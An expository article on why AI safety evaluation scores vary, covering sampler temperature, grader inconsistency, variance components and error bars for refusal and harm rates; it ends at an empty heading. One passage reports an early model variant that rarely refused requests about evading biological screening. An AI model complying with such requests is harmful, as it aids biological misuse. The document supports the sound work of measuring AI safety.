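# Sources of variation in AI safety evaluation scores: model, sampler, grader and infrastructure

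## How a safety score is produced and where it can vary

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests it should decline or handle with care. The evaluator sends the model a fixed list of requests, called the prompt set, uses a second program to label the responses, and reports the share that received a given label. Developers publish these shares in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and outside testers use them to check the developers' safeguards. Running the same model on the same prompts again usually changes some of the labels, and often changes the reported share too.

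The refusal rate is the share of responses that the labelling program marks as declining the request. The harm rate is the share it marks as harmful, which researchers call the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial, meaning written to get around a model's training. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can engage with a request and still do no harm. Some developers report the share of responses that are not harmful instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", which is 100% minus the harm rate. It also gives a refusal rate on a separate set of benign prompts, where every refusal counts as a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies.

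### From one request to a percentage

A safety evaluation might include the prompt "How can I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" The evaluation software puts the prompt in the model's chat format and sends it to the model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For the opening word, it might give "I" 60% (the start of "I can't help with that"), "Most" 30% ("Most household locks...") and "First" 10%. Nothing up to this point is random, so with exact arithmetic the same prompt would produce the same three numbers every time.

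The sampler now picks a token. Its main setting is temperature. At temperature 1, it draws from the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens. A temperature of 0.5, for example, is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, which turns 60%, 30% and 10% into roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least probable tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, so "First" drops out. The draws come from a random number generator that starts from a seed, and in principle the same seed gives the same draws. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times. Early tokens strongly affect the rest of the response.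 One that opens with "Most household locks", for example, is unlikely to end up as a refusal.

All of this runs on a serving stack: the hardware, the numerical routines, the batching of many users' requests, and the software that returns the output. Computers round arithmetic results, and the rounding can depend on how the stack groups the work. The probabilities in the neighbour's door example may therefore differ in their last digits from one request to the next.

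The finished response goes to the grader, the model or classifier that assigns the label, which many papers call the "judge". In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave the grader the request, the response and three categories: REFUSE, PARTIAL for a hedged answer with warnings, and COMPLY. A short program then recorded whichever of those words appeared first in the grader's output. Finally, the evaluator averages over the prompt set. If 20 of 400 responses count as harmful, the harm rate is 5%. This rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts PARTIAL responses as harmful.

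### Five sources of movement

One source of variation is the model, since one fixed model can give different answers to the same request, as in the 60-to-40 division over the neighbour's door. This source doesn't include differences between two companies' models, or between two training runs of the same recipe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats genuine differences between models as the signal that a test should pick up.

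The sampler is easy to confuse with the model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the sampler's settings determine how much of the resulting variation shows up in the score. Suppose the first word of the response determines whether the model refuses the invented prompt, and the word that begins a refusal has a probability of 60%. At temperature 1, the model refuses in about six runs out of ten. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, it refuses every time, so the evaluation records a pass on a request that the same model would answer in about four runs out of ten at temperature 1. Both figures are correct, but they describe the model under different conditions, so a score is hard to interpret without its temperature.

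A grader may give a different verdict when it sees the same response again, and two graders may apply different standards to it. In the serving stack, rounding can slightly change a single response, while a change of provider can alter all of them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record which provider served the model, since providers may run the same model with different context lengths or lower-precision weights. The guide does not cover refusal testing, but refusal tests use the same serving stack.

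The choice of prompts is the fifth source of variation. Nobody can test every harmful request that a user might send, so a prompt set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different rate. Conventional error bars do cover this variation.

### Random and systematic error

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For a score, the standard error is more useful. It is roughly how far the score would typically land from its long-run average if the evaluator repeated the sampling many times. With independent yes-or-no labels, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. A harm rate of 5% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving the standard error takes four times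 as many prompts.

That interval covers different sources of variation depending on what the evaluator imagines repeating. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The error bar then covers variation from the choice of prompts. It also covers the randomness of individual responses, because the labels already reflect it. *New Report*, a summary from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for the wider universe are larger because they must account for the selection of questions.

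An ordinary error bar therefore does not predict how far a rerun will move the score. If a model answers each of the 400 prompts identically every time, and the grader always labels the same answer the same way, a rerun on those prompts will not change the score. The interval still runs from 2.9% to 7.1%, because a different 400 prompts could have given a different rate. If the provider then switches overnight to a compressed copy of the model that complies slightly more often, the score shifts, and an interval computed from either day's labels does not show the cause.

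Random error raises the score on some responses and lowers it on others, so averaging over more responses reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, which shifts scores in the same direction each time. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Similarly, if a grader marks any mention of how locks work as harmful, running 40,000 prompts will produce a very precise harm rate that is still too high. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a related case in which graders that compare two answers prefer whichever comes first, which can skew the majority verdict even over repeated trials.

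Such a bias can be deliberate. Anthropic calls its grading of harmful requests "deliberately conservative", which lets its staff see a wider range of possible failures. Many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A reader who takes the resulting rate as the frequency of real harm will overestimate that frequency, and the ± figure beside the rate does not account for this error.

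Errors average out less when more responses share them. A grader's inconsistency on borderline answers is independent from one answer to the next, so its effect shrinks as the prompt set grows. Its general strictness affects the whole set, so adding prompts does not reduce the resulting error. Adding graders might, provided that they are not all biased in the same direction. This seems to matter in safety testing, since *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences among graders made up the largest share of the variance on a safety benchmark.

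### One prompt, two runs

Suppose the evaluator sends the model the question about the neighbour's door on Monday and again on Tuesday, both times at temperature 0.7. On Monday the model responds, "I can't help you get into someone else's home. If you're locked out of your own, call a locksmith," and the grader labels the response a refusal. On Tuesday it responds, "I can't help you get into someone else's home. Most household locks open when a row of small pins lines up," and the grader labels the response harmful. A change in the label for the same prompt between two runs is called a flip.

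The obvious explanation is that the model gave both "If" and "Most" a fair probability after the first sentence, and the sampler picked differently on the two days. A rounding difference in the serving stack could also have caused the different choice. If the two tokens were almost tied, a change in the last digits of their probabilities could reverse their order, and the texts would diverge even under greedy decoding. At a higher temperature with a fixed seed, rounding can also change the choice when a draw lands very close to the boundary between two tokens.

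The grader may also have produced the flip. Tuesday's response is hard to grade because it is a refusal followed by a general fact available in an encyclopedia. If the grader labeled it ten times, it might choose "refusal" six times and "harmful" four times. Had it chosen "refusal" on Tuesday, the evaluator would have recorded two refusals and no flip, although the two responses would have differed just as much. The flip may therefore have no single cause, because the sampler (or the rounding) produced a borderline response and the grader's inconsistency then changed the label.

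An evaluator who kept only the labels cannot tell these explanations apart, but saved responses can help. If Monday's and Tuesday's responses match character for character, the change must have come from the grading. The grader is usually a language model with its own sampler and serving stack, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that graders' verdicts vary even when the text is fixed. If the responses differ, all the explanations remain possible. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate random sampling but not the variation from rounding or the grader. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still flipped at temperature 0, and that some of those flips came from a grader that gave different labels to identical responses. Grader variation may also affect reasoning tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much reasoning scores vary between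 runs, acknowledges that some of the noise it attributes to the reasoning systems may come from the model that graded one of its tasks.

Flips can also leave the score unchanged. If ten prompts change from refusal to harmful and ten others change from harmful to refusal, the harm rate stays the same even though twenty labels have changed. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the model treats each request consistently.

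### What depends on the score

People use these percentages to rank models, but the gaps are often small. In Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, run without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.09% and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.94%. The 0.15-point gap is smaller than the ± figure on either score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, a larger drop than the ± figures can explain, though most of its gap to Claude Opus 5 came from the illegal substances category. How much less safe that makes the model depends on whether one agrees with the grader's strict standard for procedural detail. The intervals are much wider on longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable 5.1 scored 60% ± 14 and Mythos 5 scored 54% ± 14, so those scores don't reliably rank the two models.

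When a decision depends on a threshold, a small change in the score can change the outcome. OpenAI now runs "blocking" alignment evaluations before it makes its most capable models broadly available inside the company. Suppose a developer requires a harm rate below 5% on 400 prompts, and a model's true rate is 5.5%. If each test uses a fresh sample of prompts, the model will pass about three times in ten by chance. If the developer tests it twice and keeps the better result, the chance of passing rises to about one in two. A systematic bias in the grader shifts the effective threshold for every model, and retesting won't reveal it.

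Evaluators also check for regressions, meaning safeguards that have become worse since the last version. Some are large enough to be clear without a statistical test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Smaller regressions are harder to identify. When GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful image inputs, OpenAI judged the drop not statistically significant. The company also cautions that its graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. To find out whether a model has regressed, a developer therefore has to test the older model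 with the current prompts and grader too.

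## The statistics of splitting variance into components

Two models can have the same 10% harm rate for different reasons. One might always give a harmful response to the same tenth of the prompts and never to the rest. The other might have a 10% chance of giving a harmful response to any prompt. If an evaluator sends each prompt once and records 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, about 10% of the scores will be ones for both models. The evaluator can distinguish the models by running the same prompts again. The first model's scores will repeat exactly, while the second model's harmful responses will mostly be to different prompts.

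### Between prompts and within a prompt

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, puts numbers on this difference. Give each prompt a harm probability p, the share of its responses that would count as harmful if the evaluator sent it thousands of times under the same conditions. Then:

variance of the labels = variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p) over the prompts

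The variance of p reflects how much the prompts differ from each other, and the average of p(1 − p) reflects how much the label changes between responses to the same prompt. For yes-or-no labels, the two always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the harm rate. At a harm rate of 10% the total is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and only the split can vary. In the opening example, the whole 0.09 lies between prompts for one model and within prompts for the other. Most real models presumably fall in between. If one prompt in six draws a harmful response 60% of the time and the other five never do, the harm rate is again 10%, with 0.05 of the variance between prompts and 0.04 within them.

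Miller brought this law to language-model evaluations in 2024 and used it to work out what repeated responses are worth. With n prompts and K responses to each, the squared standard error of the average is:

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

In the one-in-six example, 200 prompts with one response each give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Collecting five responses per prompt, or 1,000 in total, reduces it to 1.7 points. Even a thousand responses per prompt would leave it at 1.6, because repeating prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from which prompts were chosen. Using 1,000 different prompts with one response each would give 0.9 points, so it is better to add new prompts than to repeat old ones when new ones are available.

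Repeating questions helps more in Miller's own example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two thirds of the variance then lies within questions, so collecting two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. For tests where the first token is the answer, such as multiple choice, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the within-question variance. This rarely helps with harm labels, which usually depend on the whole response. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, because that changes the behavior being tested.

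Repeated responses make it easy to get the standard error wrong. An evaluator who treats the 1,000 labels from 200 prompts as independent will report 0.9 points instead of the correct 1.7. Miller's remedy is to average the labels for each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the 200 averages. The same problem arises when prompts come in families. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the families made Miller's standard error three times as large. Safety prompt sets often contain one harmful request wrapped in a dozen different jailbreaks, and those twelve prompts are probably much closer to one independent draw than to twelve.

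We can also use the split to predict how much a rerun will move the score, which the ordinary error bar does not show. When the 200 prompts stay the same, only the within-prompt variance contributes, so the standard error is 1.4 points for one run and 2.0 points for the difference between two runs. A change in this model's harm rate from 10% on Monday to 12% on Tuesday would therefore not be unusual, even with the same model and serving stack.

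### Comparing two models

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the two parts data noise (between questions) and prediction noise (within a question), and measures both on a large collection of capability tests. The paper focuses mainly on comparisons between models. When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract their scores question by question and study the differences. If the same questions are hard for both models, much of the data noise cancels, but the prediction noise remains because each model's answers vary independently of the other's.

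Suppose two models each have a variance of 0.05 from data noise and 0.04 from prediction noise, and their harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. If each model is tested on a separate set of 200 prompts, with one response per prompt, the difference between their harm rates has a standard error of 3.0 points. If both are tested on the same 200 prompts, the data noise in the difference drops from 0.10 to 0.02 while the prediction noise stays at 0.08, and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Because most of the remaining variance is prediction noise, sampling five responses per prompt reduces the standard error further, to 1.3 points. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator needs about 870 shared prompts with one response each, or about 310 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% significance level.

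Wang found the same pattern in real data. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

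The finding held at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 while the total stayed about the same. It may also not apply to safety testing, because all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. Language models tend to do badly on the same mathematics problems, but two developers may draw the line between acceptable and harmful requests in very different places. If the two models' harm probabilities were uncorrelated, pairing would not reduce the noise, and data noise would again be the larger component in the example above. The capability result therefore needs to be checked on refusals before anyone assumes it carries over. It seems more likely to hold between successive versions of one model than between rival models.

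When there are only a few responses per prompt, the variance of the per-prompt averages overstates the data noise, because the averages also vary with which responses were sampled. In the 0.05 and 0.04 example, the variance of five-response averages is 0.05 + 0.04/5 = 0.058, so the evaluator has to subtract 0.008 to recover the data noise. Wang tested this on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated data noise in paired comparisons was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions doesn't remove the bias.

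Wang also shows that the spread of a few overall scores gives a poor estimate of prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers. A report that gives "the standard deviation over five runs" therefore uses the less precise of two estimates available from the same data, and it also omits data noise.

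### Adding graders

So far the label has come from one grader, whose quirks are part of the harm probability. To separate the variation due to graders, statisticians use a crossed random-effects model. In this model, each verdict is an overall average plus adjustments for the prompt, the response, the grader, and combinations of these. An adjustment for a combination is called an interaction, as when one grader is harsh only on questions about drugs. Each kind of adjustment is treated as a random draw with its own variance, and these variances are the variance components.

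A design is crossed when every grader labels every response. If each grader labels a different batch, nobody can tell a strict grader from a batch of harmful responses. With n prompts, K responses to each prompt, G graders and R verdicts from each grader on each response, the squared standard error of the harm rate is the sum of the components in this table, each divided by the number in the last column.

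| Component | What it means in a safety test | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some requests draw harmful responses more often | n |
| Response within prompt | The same request gets different responses | n × K |
| Grader | One grader is stricter than another on everything | G |
| Prompt × grader | A grader is strict about one kind of request | n × G |
| Response × grader | Graders disagree about one particular response | n × K × G |
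| Repeat verdict | A grader changes its label for the same response | n × K × G × R |

The grader row is the only one without n, which is why more prompts do not reduce the error from a grader's general strictness.

The evaluation's design determines which variance components an evaluator can separate. With one response per prompt, the prompt and response components merge into a single number. With one verdict from each grader on each response, a lasting disagreement between graders about a response cannot be distinguished from random variation in their verdicts. Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that an evaluator cannot tell from a single graded answer whether a model is particularly weak on that question or had an unlucky draw.

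Each repeat must also be a new response from the grader. For *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 verdicts from nine graders on quality benchmarks, three per case. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned byte-identical copies of earlier answers, because the gateway between the software and the graders had stored them. Taken at face value, those data would have put the repeat component at zero and the graders' consistency at 100%.

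### From a pilot to a planned design

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, uses the variance components to plan evaluations. In a generalizability study, or G-study, the evaluator runs a crossed pilot and estimates the components. In a decision study, or D-study, the evaluator puts those estimates into the formula with new values of n, K, G and R to calculate the standard error of each proposed design. The D-study needs no new data, but its results are only as accurate as the pilot's estimates.

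The usual method for the G-study is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the component values that make the observed labels most probable. It tends to underestimate variances because it measures spread around an average calculated from the same data, and data lie closer to their own average than to the true one. Suppose three graders give harm rates of 7%, 10% and 13%. The squared distances from the average are 9, 0 and 9. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides their sum by three, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points. REML uses only the differences among the scores, which don't depend on the overall average. Three graders supply only two independent differences, so REML divides by two, which gives 3 points.

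In a full pilot, the software makes this kind of correction for all the components at once. It also subtracts the part of the spread among graders that their scattered disagreements over single responses would produce anyway. When every cell of the design is filled, REML normally gives the same answers as analysis of variance, the older method of comparing averages. REML has the advantage when some verdicts are missing, for instance because a grader returned an unreadable label. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) randomly deleted 3% of the ratings in a simulated dataset, and no component changed by more than 0.001.

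Kishore's tutorial also shows why splitting the variance is useful, with a simulation in which three language models grade 120 short texts by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one grader with one wording had an agreement of .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences among the texts, was only .74 for a single rating when other graders and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same combination raised it to .78, while four ratings spread over two graders and two wordings raised it to .88. Kishore chose the variance components for illustration, so the figures are not evidence about actual graders. They do show that a grader's high agreement with itself doesn't establish the more important point, that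 other graders and wordings would give similar scores.

The harm-rate example shows how a D-study uses a grader component. Suppose graders' average harm rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a variance of 0.0009. The calculation leaves out the interactions.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Graders | Grader spread included? | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | No | 2.1 points |
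| 200 | 5 | 1 | No | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | Yes | 3.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 2.7 points |

Adding two graders lowers the standard error more than using ten times as many prompts. The three-grader design needs 200 responses and 600 verdicts, while the larger prompt set needs 2,000 of each. With the grader included in the calculation, sampling five responses per prompt lowers the standard error by only a fifth of a point, though it looked worthwhile when the grader was left out.

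With a single grader, the ordinary 95% interval becomes less reliable as the prompt set grows. If an evaluator picks the grader at random and uses 200 prompts, the interval contains the average over all graders only about 74% of the time, assuming normal distributions. With 2,000 prompts, this falls to 33%, because the interval narrows around that one grader's average score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found this effect in a resampling experiment on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals based on one grader and one wording of its instructions had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% by 2,000 matches.

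Leaving out the interactions makes little difference when the aim is to estimate a single harm rate. Even a prompt-by-grader component of 0.02, more than twenty times the variance from general strictness, would add only 0.0001 to the squared standard error with 200 prompts and one grader. The omission would matter more if a grader were harsh on an entire category of requests, because the effect would then average out over a handful of categories instead of 200 prompts.

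If the same grader labels two models' responses, its general strictness mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores. Any tendency to favor one model's style over the other's remains, and adding prompts does not reduce it. If this tendency has a standard deviation of 1 point per model, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below 1.4 points with one grader.

Anand measured this floor on quality benchmarks, where graders gave each answer from 0 to 5 points. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the generalizability coefficient with a single grader could not exceed 0.600, however many questions were used. That figure covers all nine graders, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, the limit was 0.798. When graders chose between two answers instead of scoring each one alone, the limit rose to 0.986,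 but the graders were biased toward whichever answer came first. Anand did not test harm labels, but a developer that uses one grader to compare its own model with a competitor's has the same kind of floor and cannot measure it without a second grader.

The main weakness of most G-studies is their small number of graders. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance among three graders was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In the harm-rate example, if a pilot with three graders produces that standard deviation of 3 points, the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.6 to 19 points, even if each grader's average is known exactly. A D-study built on three graders can show that the grader matters but can't estimate the size of the effect with any precision.

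### Fixed or random

Whether the 3 points belong in the error bar depends on what the harm rate means. If it means "the share of responses that this grader labels harmful", the grader is a fixed factor, and its strictness is part of the definition. If it means "the share that a competent grader would label harmful", the grader is a random factor, drawn from a population of graders that the evaluator could equally well have used. For the same 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 points under the first definition and 3.7 under the second. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three graders as fixed raised the generalizability coefficient of the full panel from .93 to .98.

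A developer that compares a new version of its model with the old one, using the same grader for both, can reasonably treat the grader as fixed. A system card that reports to the public how often a model produces harmful content makes a broader claim that extends to other graders, even if its error bar treats the grader as fixed, because hardly any reader cares how one particular classifier labels the outputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* mixes the two approaches. It calls graders fixed because evaluators choose them on purpose, but its interval includes a term for generalizing to new ones. The paper acknowledges that this makes the interval too wide for the chosen panel, with coverage of 99% to 100% instead of the intended 95%.

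The random-factor treatment has its own problem because nobody has defined the population of graders. Evaluators pick three or four well-known models, often trained on overlapping data, and the spread among them may be smaller than the spread among all defensible graders. Anand's two limits for MT-Bench show how much the answer can depend on which graders are included. The spread also doesn't reveal an error that all the graders share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated graders, and no check of reliability or of agreement with human raters detected it. It was found only when the analysis compared the gap between machine and human scores with the length of the text.

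The same choice arises for prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) makes it explicit by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which applies to the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which applies to all similar ones. In the harm-rate example with five responses per prompt, the standard error is 0.6 points for the 200 prompts and 1.7 points for the wider population of requests. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population.

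The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, but according to NIST's summary, it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Someone who wants to know whether a model has become less safe on a particular list of forbidden requests since last week should use the narrower interval. Most other readers want the wider one, since users will also make requests that aren't on the list.

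Keller and colleagues also tested a generalized linear mixed model, a version of the random-effects model for yes-or-no data, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but one task had larger differences between questions and the other had less consistent answers to each question. A safety evaluator would want to make the same distinction for a harm rate. If the harmful responses come from a few prompts that fail every time, the developer can look for what those prompts have in common. If every prompt fails occasionally, there may be no common feature to find.

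### Small samples and rates near zero

Safety evaluations often report scores by category, and some categories have very few prompts. For such data, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical Bayesian models in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a statement of which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A hierarchical model also assumes that the categories' rates come from a common distribution, so results from each category inform the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

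Suppose the overall harm rate is 10%, and true rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a category has ten prompts and three harmful responses, its raw rate is 30%, but the pooled estimate is only about 14%, because ten labels are weak evidence. With 30 harmful responses out of 100 prompts, the pooled estimate would be about 25%. Pooling protects against alarm over a few unlucky draws, but it can also hide a real problem in a category with too few prompts. A safety report that uses pooled estimates should therefore print the raw counts beside them.

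Pooling can also change what the headline number means. In one of the paper's examples, a model scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is near 65%, midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it may be one for a general statement about ability. But using this estimate amounts to deciding to weight the domains equally, and an evaluator could do that without a Bayesian model.

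Their advice on repeated trials applies more directly. On GAIA, a test in which models use tools to complete tasks, most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1 over repeated attempts. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution, fitted these data better than one that did not let the probability vary by task. Refusals may well follow a similar pattern, with many prompts that a model always declines and a few that it always answers. Wang found that one particular beta distribution fits many capability tests, and it implies that the variance is split evenly between and within questions. For a 10% rate, each part would be 0.045, close to the 0.05 and 0.04 used above.

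Methods that work for harm rates around 10% fail near zero, where the best safety scores lie. For example, one harmful response in 200 gives a rate of 0.5% and an ordinary 95% interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a harm rate can't be negative. The grader component has the same problem, because graders whose averages vary by 3 points on either side of a 10% rate can't vary that much on both sides of a 1% rate.

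A logit model avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, and then converting back to a rate. For one harmful response in 200, it gives an interval from about 0.07% to 3.5%. On this scale, a grader spread of 3 points around a 10% rate becomes roughly 0.3 points around a 1% rate, which doesn't imply negative rates. The choice of model matters less in the middle of the range. When *Hidden Measurement Error* repeated its analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test with a logit model, at accuracies near 84%, the share of variance due to questions fell only from 72.2% to 71.4%.

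Bayesian logit models need a suitable prior at these rates. In its worked examples, HiBayES uses a prior for average performance that puts 95% of its weight on rates between about 12% and 88%, which is sensible for capability benchmarks. Applied by itself to 2 harmful responses in 200, a prior of that shape would raise the estimated harm rate from 1% to about 2.8%. Anyone estimating harm rates therefore needs to follow Luettgau and colleagues' advice to choose priors that fit the test and to check what those priors imply before looking at the data.

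When there are no harmful responses, the ordinary standard error is zero and the log-odds are infinite, so neither method gives a usable interval. An evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the harm rate. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses to N independent prompts is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Seeing no harmful responses to 200 prompts therefore rules out harm rates above about 1.5%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, an evaluator needs the same result on about 3,000 prompts.

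N should be the number of independent observations. If an evaluator collects five responses to each of 200 prompts and none is harmful, the bound is 0.3% only if all prompts carry the same risk. If the risk is concentrated in rare prompts that fail every time, the bound stays at 1.5% despite the extra responses. A result with no harmful responses can't show which is the case. The bound also assumes that the grader labels every response correctly. If the grader misses one harmful response in five, independently each time, the bound rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%. If it never detects a certain type of harm, the result gives no bound for that type.

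## Repeated responses and decoding settings

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the within-prompt variance from a harm rate, so the score barely changes between runs. But temperature also affects the harm rate itself, and the steadier score may be well above or below the rate users encounter.

### What temperature and top-p do to a refusal

A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the sampler converts the logits into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of token i is:

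p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A T below 1 stretches the gaps between logits, and a T above 1 shrinks them. At temperature 2, the openings "I", "Most" and "First" in the neighbour's door example go from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 47%, 33% and 19%.

If the software applies the temperature before top-p, the temperature also changes which tokens top-p excludes. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 removed "First". At temperature 2, "I" and "Most" have a combined probability of only 81%, so top-p keeps "First" as well. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens at any temperature.

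If whether the model refuses depends only on the first token, and that token has only two possible values, then the odds of a refusal at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time at temperature 1 is refused 99.7% of the time at 0.5 and 81% of the time at 2. A prompt that it refuses 40% of the time at temperature 1 is refused 31% of the time at 0.5 and 45% at 2. Lowering the temperature makes each prompt's more likely outcome even more likely, while raising it moves every prompt closer to an even split. Whether the overall refusal rate rises or falls therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

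Real responses involve hundreds of draws, and at high temperatures the text can become incoherent. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in seven open models at temperatures from 1 to 2. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of responses as garbled at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They had to switch to another way of cutting off unlikely tokens before they could measure refusals. Garbled text is rarely useful to someone planning harm, so a very high temperature can lower a harm rate for reasons unrelated to the model's safety training.

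### Model and sampler share one component

The variance of repeated responses can't be divided uniquely between the model and the sampler, because it requires both a spread of probabilities from the model and a random draw by the sampler. Suppose a prompt has a 60% chance of a refusal at temperature 1. The variance of its label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Greedy decoding reduces this to zero, which suggests that all of it comes from the sampler. But if the evaluator keeps the temperature at 1 and switches to a model that refuses 99.9% of the time, the variance falls to about 0.001, which suggests that nearly all of it came from the original model.

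The practical solution is to treat the random draw as a single variance component, the response within a prompt, and to treat temperature and top-p as fixed factors. These settings are deliberate choices that shift the expected score, so the definition of the harm rate should include them. An average over temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 describes a product only if its users spread their requests over those settings.

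The seed is a random factor because evaluators want results that apply beyond the particular seeds they used. How they assign seeds can matter a great deal. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and measured how often it still refused them with random sampling, using ten seeds. At temperature 2, Gemma 4 E4B still refused 86% of 967 such prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, but the rate had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across seeds. If the draws for each prompt had been independent, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.1 points.

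A plausible explanation is that every request in a run started from the same seed. The same random numbers would then have picked the opening tokens for hundreds of prompts, and an unlucky number could have prevented many refusals at once. Adding more prompts doesn't average out this kind of error. Evaluators can avoid it by giving each request its own seed. Wang similarly describes measuring prediction noise by changing the seed for each question.

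### Larsen's measurements on refusals

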